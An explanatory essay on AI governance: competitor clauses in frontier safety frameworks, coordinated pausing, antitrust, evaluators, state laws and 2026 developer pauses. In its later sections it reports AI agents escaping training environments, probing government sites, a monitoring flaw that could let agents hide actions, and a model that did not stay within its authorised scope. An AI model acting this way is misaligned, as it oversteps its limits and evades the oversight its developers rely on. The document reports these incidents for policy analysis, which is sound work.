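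Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals as one consideration among several. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. For models that automate AI research, the framework doesn't list other companies' deployment safeguards as a consideration, but it keeps the security comparison. An earlier version went further, and adoption of the whole approach could depend on whether other organisations did the same. Google removed that line in September 2025, according to Williams and colleagues.

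Under the framework Meta published in February 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would reach the threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other company's model. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice.

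The oldest promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which committed the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, so the promise would be easy to avoid. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reports that the operating principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside. But the Charter was still on the company's website in June, so it's hard to tell whether the promise stands.

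### The case for a clause

A safeguard prevents harm only if the people it stops can't get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for cyberattacks and the developer's safeguards stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 then succeed with a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards have prevented 10 attacks instead of 90. The developer still pays the full cost of the safeguards, including revenue lost from legitimate customers who leave because the safeguards interrupt their work. Some of those customers may move to the rival, which then has more money for its next model.

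The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because outsiders can then test the model's capabilities directly and its developer can't withdraw it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company use this comparison for safeguards that protect model weights, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the company may use it for other safeguards.

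Companies may overstate what they lose by being stricter. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, protect a company after an accident and leave it better prepared for later regulation.

### GovAI's criticism

To use a clause like OpenAI's properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious problems with establishing each of these, and note that the companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would do it.

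Developers have trouble judging the capabilities of their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on press releases and model cards, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. An overestimate makes the rival appear to have crossed a threshold when it hasn't, which gives the developer an excuse to relax its own commitment.

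A developer is more likely to underestimate a competitor's safeguards than to overestimate them. Companies keep some protections secret, and others can't be detected from a model's answers. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. A developer that can't rigorously measure its own safeguards can hardly show that a competitor's are worse.

Even if a developer has perfect information about its rival, the effect of lowering safeguards on total risk depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, the risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm together. An attacker might also stay with a famous model out of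 habit and succeed once its developer lowers the safeguards.

Accidents don't fit the argument at all. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice or encourages a user to attempt suicide, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second company that drops its protections puts its own users at risk, whatever the first company did. The risk of losing control also adds up. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the combined risk is almost 2%, or more if escaped models help each other.

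The brief's last objection applies even to companies that judge all this correctly. One careless company can lower the standard for the rest, since each of them is allowed to match it. Or each company may make a series of small cuts to its safeguards that add up to a large one. No aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. AI companies that relax their safeguards may also lose public trust and face lawsuits, because a company that once put a safeguard in place can't easily claim later that the danger was unforeseeable.

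This is an argument about incentives. The brief doesn't document any company lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses, so we don't know how often that would happen. But policy wording can spread between companies, as safeguards can. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Two developers who misjudge each other

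Errors in judging a competitor's safeguards can accumulate. In an invented example, two developers each block 90% of attempts to misuse their models. Every quarter, each estimates the other's rate as two percentage points too low, because some safeguards are invisible from outside. Their clauses allow them to lower their own rate to that estimate, and both do, so both rates fall by two points each quarter.

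After one quarter both companies block 88% of attempts, so each company's next estimate of the other is 86%. After a year they block 82%, and the share of attempts that gets through has risen from 10% to 18%. After two years that share is 26%. Both companies block the same share throughout, and no single cut is larger than two points.

The table compares this result with those of other rules. In the last two rows, the error is random, so each company is equally likely to see its rival as two points too weak or two points too strong.

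| Rule | Error in judging the rival | Attempts blocked after a year | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come down to the rival's level | Always 2 points too low | 82% | 18% |
| Come down, but stay 1 point above the rival | Always 2 points too low | 86% | 14% |
| Come down, but stay 3 points above the rival | Always 2 points too low | 90% | 10% |
| Come down, but never below 85% | Always 2 points too low | 85% | 15% |
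| Come down to the rival's level | 2 points too low or too high | 86% on average | 14% |
| Move down or up to the rival's level | 2 points too low or too high | 90% on average | 10% |

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's would stop the decline if both companies judged each other's safeguards accurately, since neither could go below the other. If they misjudge them, the condition works only if the required margin is at least as large as the error, and OpenAI doesn't specify a margin.

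If a clause only lets a company lower its safeguards to match a rival's, random errors in judging the rival also push standards down. The company lowers its safeguards when it underestimates the rival's, but does nothing when it overestimates them. Allowing adjustments in both directions removes this drift. It doesn't help if both companies consistently underrate each other, which they probably would, because outsiders can't see some safeguards and each company has a commercial reason to think badly of its competitor.

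### Pausing together

Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by making a commitment jointly. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some research and development and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The developers would then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and nobody would resume until the safety requirements were met.

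Under the scheme, a developer that reports a danger loses less ground because its rivals have to stop too. Under a purely individual commitment, they would continue while it stopped. However, a developer that is behind might welcome a pause that holds back the leader, and competitors learn from the notice that a capability is within reach. Notices therefore need to describe the danger without explaining how the developer produced it.

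Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure. Companies could instead sign an agreement to pause, or all submit their models to one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires the tests and the pause. In the long run, Anthropic would also like third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

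Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as one of the main obstacles. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty has a similar rule. An agreement among leading companies to withhold new products resembles a cartel's agreement to limit supply, even if its purpose is safety.

Companies that agree to limit competition can't rely on good intentions as a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't allow competitors to restrict competition on the grounds that it is harmful. European law exempts agreements that bring benefits if the companies show that consumers receive a fair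 share of those benefits, that the restriction is indispensable and that substantial competition remains.

The versions probably differ in how much antitrust risk they create for companies. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement with anyone. A signed agreement among the leading developers carries the most risk, and a legal requirement carries the least because the government has made the decision. The risk of using a shared auditor depends largely on what information the auditor passes between companies. The auditor can tell companies that a model failed a test without sharing prices, customers or release dates.

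A clause that amounts to "we will stop if you stop" is worth having a lawyer review, even if one company publishes it alone. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A promise about catastrophic risk is very different, and a regulator may well treat it differently. Companies can reduce the legal uncertainty by limiting the clause to named dangers and asking the competition authorities for their view before signing anything.

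### When nobody knows where the danger line is

A joint commitment also needs a shared idea of where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this matters in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*. They put students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges.

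In some groups, every player knew the threshold was 150 chips. In others, the players knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the players knew the exact size of the loss.

Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and the groups almost always suffered the loss.

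This follows from the payoffs. Suppose the threshold is 150 and all ten players plan to give 15 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back a chip raises the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus €0.05 in lost return, so the player ends up €0.80 better off, even though the chip was worth about €2 to the whole group, twice its price.

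By the same arithmetic, a player gains by holding back unless the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges of different widths and found such a dividing line in behaviour. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide. Reducing the uncertainty therefore achieves little unless the range becomes narrow enough to cross that line.

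The uncertainty is wide for AI. METR's interval for a single model's time horizon covered almost three doublings, and that reflects only uncertainty in the measurement, not uncertainty about which horizon is dangerous. A joint pledge to stay below "dangerous capability" is close to the version of the game in which the students failed, even though they had made pledges.

Other features of the experiment match AI development less well. There are fewer leading developers than players in a group, they interact repeatedly, and they can respond when one of them stops cooperating. This should make cooperation easier than it was for the students. But the students' contributions were added together, so one player could make up for another who gave too little. In AI, one developer may be able to cross the threshold alone, however careful the others are. A developer that stops cooperating may also win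 a market, whereas a student who did so saved a few euros. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation that would otherwise hold, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a pact among four or five AI companies is to fail.

Developers can agree on a line, such as the first completion of the 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues use, even though they can't remove the uncertainty about where the real danger begins. An agreed line makes it clear who has crossed it, but it doesn't restore cooperation by itself, because each company knows that crossing it may do no harm. Crossing it therefore has to carry a penalty whether or not a disaster follows. In the students' game, a penalty of a little over €0.80 for each expensive chip held back would have been enough.

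### What a well-made clause specifies

The published clauses cover only some of what a developer would need to settle.

| Part of the clause | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Rigorous" confirmation of the rival's capability and safeguards | Clear or strong evidence before a duty to delay begins | No standard stated for the comparison |
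| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, and sometimes the board and a trust | Not specified |
| Public notice | Yes | An explanation in its regular risk reports, which it may redact | None attached to the comparison |
| Floor | More protective than the rival, with no fixed minimum | Present protections against known chemical and biological weapons | None attached to the comparison |
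| Way back up | None | An effort to match better safeguards that cost about the same | None attached to the comparison |

The clause can require the developer to run its own tests on the rival's model if the public can use it, and otherwise to get evidence from the rival or confirmation from an outside evaluator. The developer then states how far off its estimate could be and keeps a margin larger than that. Ending a duty should require as much proof as starting one, and Anthropic's clause on leads does not meet that standard.

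The decision should not rest only with the executives who want to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. Anthropic is stricter. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report if an argument that other companies' models already pose the risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, criticises Google for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

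Public notice is most useful before the change takes effect. The developer names the rival model it is comparing itself with, the safeguard it intends to lower and its evidence, then allows a few weeks for replies. If the developer has underrated the rival, the rival can correct the mistake, which would have stopped the decline in the example above. If the notice comes only afterwards, the rival may already have started lowering its own safeguards in response.

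The floor should cover every harm that a rival's conduct doesn't make inevitable. That includes accidents, which increase with the number of users, and loss of control, where each extra model adds risk. For misuse, the developer can set a minimum and measure all its reductions against its starting level. A total limit of five points would have halted both companies in the example during the third quarter.

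A reduction in safeguards can expire after 90 days unless the developer gathers fresh evidence and repeats the decision. It can also end at once if the rival strengthens its safeguards or withdraws its model. In the meantime, the developer has to keep the lowered safeguard working and keep the staff who run it, because otherwise restoring it would take as long as building it did.

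## Making a commitment believable

Even a careful competitor clause may change nobody's behaviour, because rivals have seen companies drop such promises before. A promise is easier to believe if outsiders can see whether the developer keeps it, if the executive who wants the release isn't the one who decides whether it goes ahead, and if breaking the promise would leave the developer worse off than keeping it.

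Suppose a company promises not to use a new model internally until its monitoring works. Competitors can't see internal use, so even a large fine for breaking the promise would not reassure them unless someone could detect a breach. An outside inspector who could detect one would not reassure them either if the company lost nothing by being caught.

### When sanctions make a pledge work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models pledges backed by sanctions. In the model, developers race for a prize and choose whether to work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's own gains. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, so profitable choices spread.

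As an invented example, suppose cutting corners is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of disaster. Two safe developers each earn 0.5 per unit of time. If both cut corners, each earns 0.375 on average. If only one does, it always finishes first, so it averages 0.75 and its rival gets nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, and both end up with 0.375 instead of 0.5. At these speeds, when the risk is between about 33% and 78%, cutting corners spreads even though everyone would earn more by being safe. Below 33%, the developers do better by taking the risk, so a regulator who punished all risk-taking would leave them worse off.

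Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to sign a binding pledge, and sanction only signatories who break it. In the example, a signatory gains 0.25 by cheating on an honest partner, so a slightly larger sanction makes cheating a net loss. If signatories work safely only when racing each other, a developer that refuses to sign can't exploit them. In the short races they examined, these pledges led to good outcomes in every scenario, whether other signatories or an institution imposed the sanctions.

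The result depends on someone detecting and punishing breaches, and AI developers have only begun to set up ways to do either. The model also assumes that the developer that causes a disaster bears all of the harm. In reality outsiders would suffer too, so developers might refuse to sign a pledge in cases where the public would want them to.

### Publication and the record so far

The weakest way to make a commitment believable is to publish it, which lets outsiders compare it with whatever conduct they can see. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen signatories against a rubric based on the eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, starting in 2023. Companies got credit only for conduct they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting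 model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. But competitors can't tell from the public record whether a company is keeping its defences secret or neglecting them.

A company can also keep its commitments easily by promising very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

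Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise whether it pauses or not, so rivals can't use the promise to predict what it will do.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn from accidents. One of the researchers helped design that standard. Stelling and colleagues measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether companies kept them. A developer with a low score may still behave well, but its framework gives others little reason to expect it.

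Readers also need to be able to tell when a commitment's text changes. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. It hadn't flagged the change in its main version history, but had discussed it in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

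Some observers already doubt that developers will follow these documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. But thezvi also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. On that view, a company's judgement is a better guide to its behaviour than the text of its commitments.

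Companies can make what they publish more informative by reporting the same measurements regularly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI labs to track and report such signs that AI is speeding up its own development. For now, each company chooses what to measure and does the measuring itself.

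### Outside review

A reviewer can ask to see evidence that the company would not make public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

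Anthropic gave METR more access after this criticism, which is some evidence that reviewers can be blunt without losing access. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers supply it with model access and tokens. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund the organisation. METR therefore depends on companies mostly for access, which they can withdraw.

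Reviewers also help by reading the private version of a report. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below its threshold of two, but readers couldn't tell how close to the threshold the company thought it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97.

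A review of a company's documents can't uncover a problem the company has missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks that Anthropic at first failed to notice and later disclosed. Finding the gap sooner would have required testing the classifier itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

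In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to that of an employee. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to see this material on the public's behalf.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing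 the redacted text.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with six independent evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. In return, binding agreements restrict the evaluators, and even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work.

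Other evaluators have had less freedom. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that these researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

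METR's terms have also varied between its projects at Anthropic. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an agreement that let Anthropic edit the summary. It didn't try to verify compliance with any threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication.

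| Work in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, through a programming interface, for ten business days | Could review and edit the summary |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| Pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff, under escort | Could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
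| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Sensitive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see | Can redact within narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |

A veto matters even if the company doesn't use it in a particular case, because readers can't know whether it has blocked other reviews. The embedded terms largely solve this problem for METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

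METR's best-known findings since October come from the study of research speed. In a post carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedded team and began well before it. Scripps News reports that METR analysed about 11 weeks of data, and thezvi reports that it also held about 15 interviews and wrote a full report of around 100 pages.

METR's benchmark estimate of the speedup was 1.9, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, a slightly wider range than the estimate's interval. It attributed most of the present acceleration to AI. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

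Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose a friendlier team, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, which outside experts see as a threat to independence. Reuters, in the report NDTV carried, also found that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks.

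### Why rivals may doubt a warning

An evaluator's finding can show that a developer kept its promise, and the developer may also want to use it to persuade others to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines when such persuasion works. In the model, two labs each have a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

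The first result is a trap in which labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk thresholds too high to act on. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. A published capability threshold can therefore look reassuring but never trigger any action.

The second result is that a rival may start to doubt all the evidence a lab shares if the lab discloses only the evidence that makes a danger look worse. In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and expects the lab to warn 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. A warning raises the rival's estimate to about 69%. If the rival suspects that the lab would warn 50% of the time even when there is no danger, to slow competitors down, the same warning raises its estimate to only about 31%.

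According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself. In the example, if the rival's tests would expose three out of four false warnings and never reject a true one, a warning that passed them would raise the rival's estimate that the warning is true from 31% to 64%.

A suspicious rival could read Anthropic's warning as a commercial move, because the company wants the industry to slow down, was about to sell shares to the public when METR reported in November, and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's agreement with much of Anthropic's account makes that reading less plausible, but only to a rival that trusts METR. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let someone outside the industry check it without revealing the details to competitors.

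An evaluator that works with several developers could also help by telling each company whether the others see similar dangers, and by helping rivals notice sooner if one of them secretly speeds up development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. But METR's team at Anthropic is kept strictly separate to protect the company's secrets, which makes comparing developers harder.

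### Boards, trusts and contracts

Evaluators can report that a safeguard is missing, but they usually can't stop a release. A board or trust can, if the company gives it that power. This takes the decision away from people whose work and bonuses depend on the launch, but only if its members don't depend on the launch themselves and someone outside the launch team informs them.

Stelling and colleagues found few such arrangements among the twelve companies. Seven scored zero on involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a role in detail. Companies also had the most to gain from copying one another in governance, where adopting the best existing practices would give a company a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. These arrangements need no new science, so a company can't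 easily blame their absence on technical uncertainty.

A company that creates a board committee can usually weaken it later, but an agreement with an outside party can make that harder. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about its safety committee, which can halt a model's release. If OpenAI wanted to remove that power, it would have to answer to public officials as well as its own directors.

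A developer could also sign a contract with a customer, an insurer or a charity. It might deposit a sum that it forfeits if it uses a model before an outside evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. The sum has to exceed what the developer would gain by using the model early, and the contract has to specify the test and who judges the result. The other party also needs a reason to enforce the contract. A customer eager for the new model might waive the penalty, whereas a charity that would receive the money has a strong reason to claim it. The known contracts between developers and evaluators mostly constrain the evaluators, by restricting what they may reveal.

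### What the law enforces

Laws can impose penalties that a company can't waive. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315.

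The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
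| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risk | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in $1 million in less than a day. The EU's 3% fine equals about eleven days of revenue. In the earlier cost example, even a developer that had prepared early would keep its promise only if breaking it carried a penalty worth nearly three months of delay. A single Californian fine would rarely match that. A court might count several violations, but Stelling and colleagues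 note that the law is unclear about what counts as one.

An early dispute shows why precise wording matters. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI denied the accusation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

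The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has no legal force. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that dismissed its auditor would face criticism rather than a fine.

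The accord still covers something that California's SB 53 leaves out, because the law doesn't require an outside audit. California can punish a company for breaking its own policy, but only if the state learns of the breach. The accord provides for evaluators who might discover one, though they have no power to punish the company. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced its evaluators, so the pledge may have had some influence. But Anthropic had promised such assessments before signing, so we can't credit the accord with the change.

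### Following a policy and keeping it strict

A duty to follow a published policy doesn't oblige a company to write a strict one. Suppose one developer promises to pause at a threshold, another writes that it "may consider" pausing, and both cross it without pausing. Under a law like SB 53, only the first has broken its policy. The law therefore gives companies some reason to be vague, especially if their lawyers expect the text to end up in court.

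The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their policies said. The final version dropped this prohibition and moved closer to California's approach. EU law goes further than either state's law because it requires companies to reduce systemic risk regardless of their own policies. Under the code of practice, companies also have to justify their criteria for acceptable risk and may not proceed when the risk is unacceptable. But each company proposes its own criteria, so the strictness of the rule depends on the AI Office.

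Nobody has shown that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer, and the discretionary wording that Stelling and colleagues found was there before the law took effect. Companies may also be separating their legal duties from their broader promises. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. This lets a company make an ambitious promise in the voluntary document and one that is easier to keep in the legal document. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because it can also apply to what a company says outside its compliance framework.

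Because the fine is small, at most $1 million for a violation, a developer has little to gain by weakening its whole policy and may lose customers or staff if it does. If legislators raised the fine without setting minimum content for the policies, they would deter breaches but also give developers a stronger reason to promise less.

Legislators could let companies choose their own thresholds but require them to specify, for each one, what they will do when a model crosses it, who decides and how soon. A company could still promise very little, but customers, rivals and regulators would be able to understand what it had promised.

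## What happened when developers paused or delayed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their work several times in 2026. Both companies describe these steps as their own decisions, so they are cases of unilateral restraint. Most of the pauses before November followed security incidents in which AI agents got out of their training or testing environments and reached outside systems.

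| Developer | Date | What stopped | What continued | Length | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Runs without those tools | Varied by run | Incident | New security controls for each run |
| OpenAI | Announced August 18 | Reinforcement-learning training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks | Incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
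| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller-scale training and tests | Until August 28 | Incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards |
| OpenAI | September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Unclear | Incident | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | Reported September 28 | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Internal safety tests | None reported |
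| Anthropic | Summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | Incidents | None reported |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Security work, and sale of existing models | At least six weeks | The company's own judgement | Enough progress on safety and security by January |
| Anthropic | Announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Open-ended | The company's own judgement | Better detection of misuse |
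| Anthropic | Announced November 30 | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety research, and research with older models | 14 days per model | End of training | The 14 days have passed |

### What stopped and what kept going

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. After the July incident, OpenAI first cut off its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece. Some work resumed under new controls, and some needed changes first. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and used smaller runs to check how its models behaved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on August 28.

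The September halt was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Two months later, it was still unclear whether the halt had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report. Such uncertainty makes a pause hard for rivals to match.

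Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

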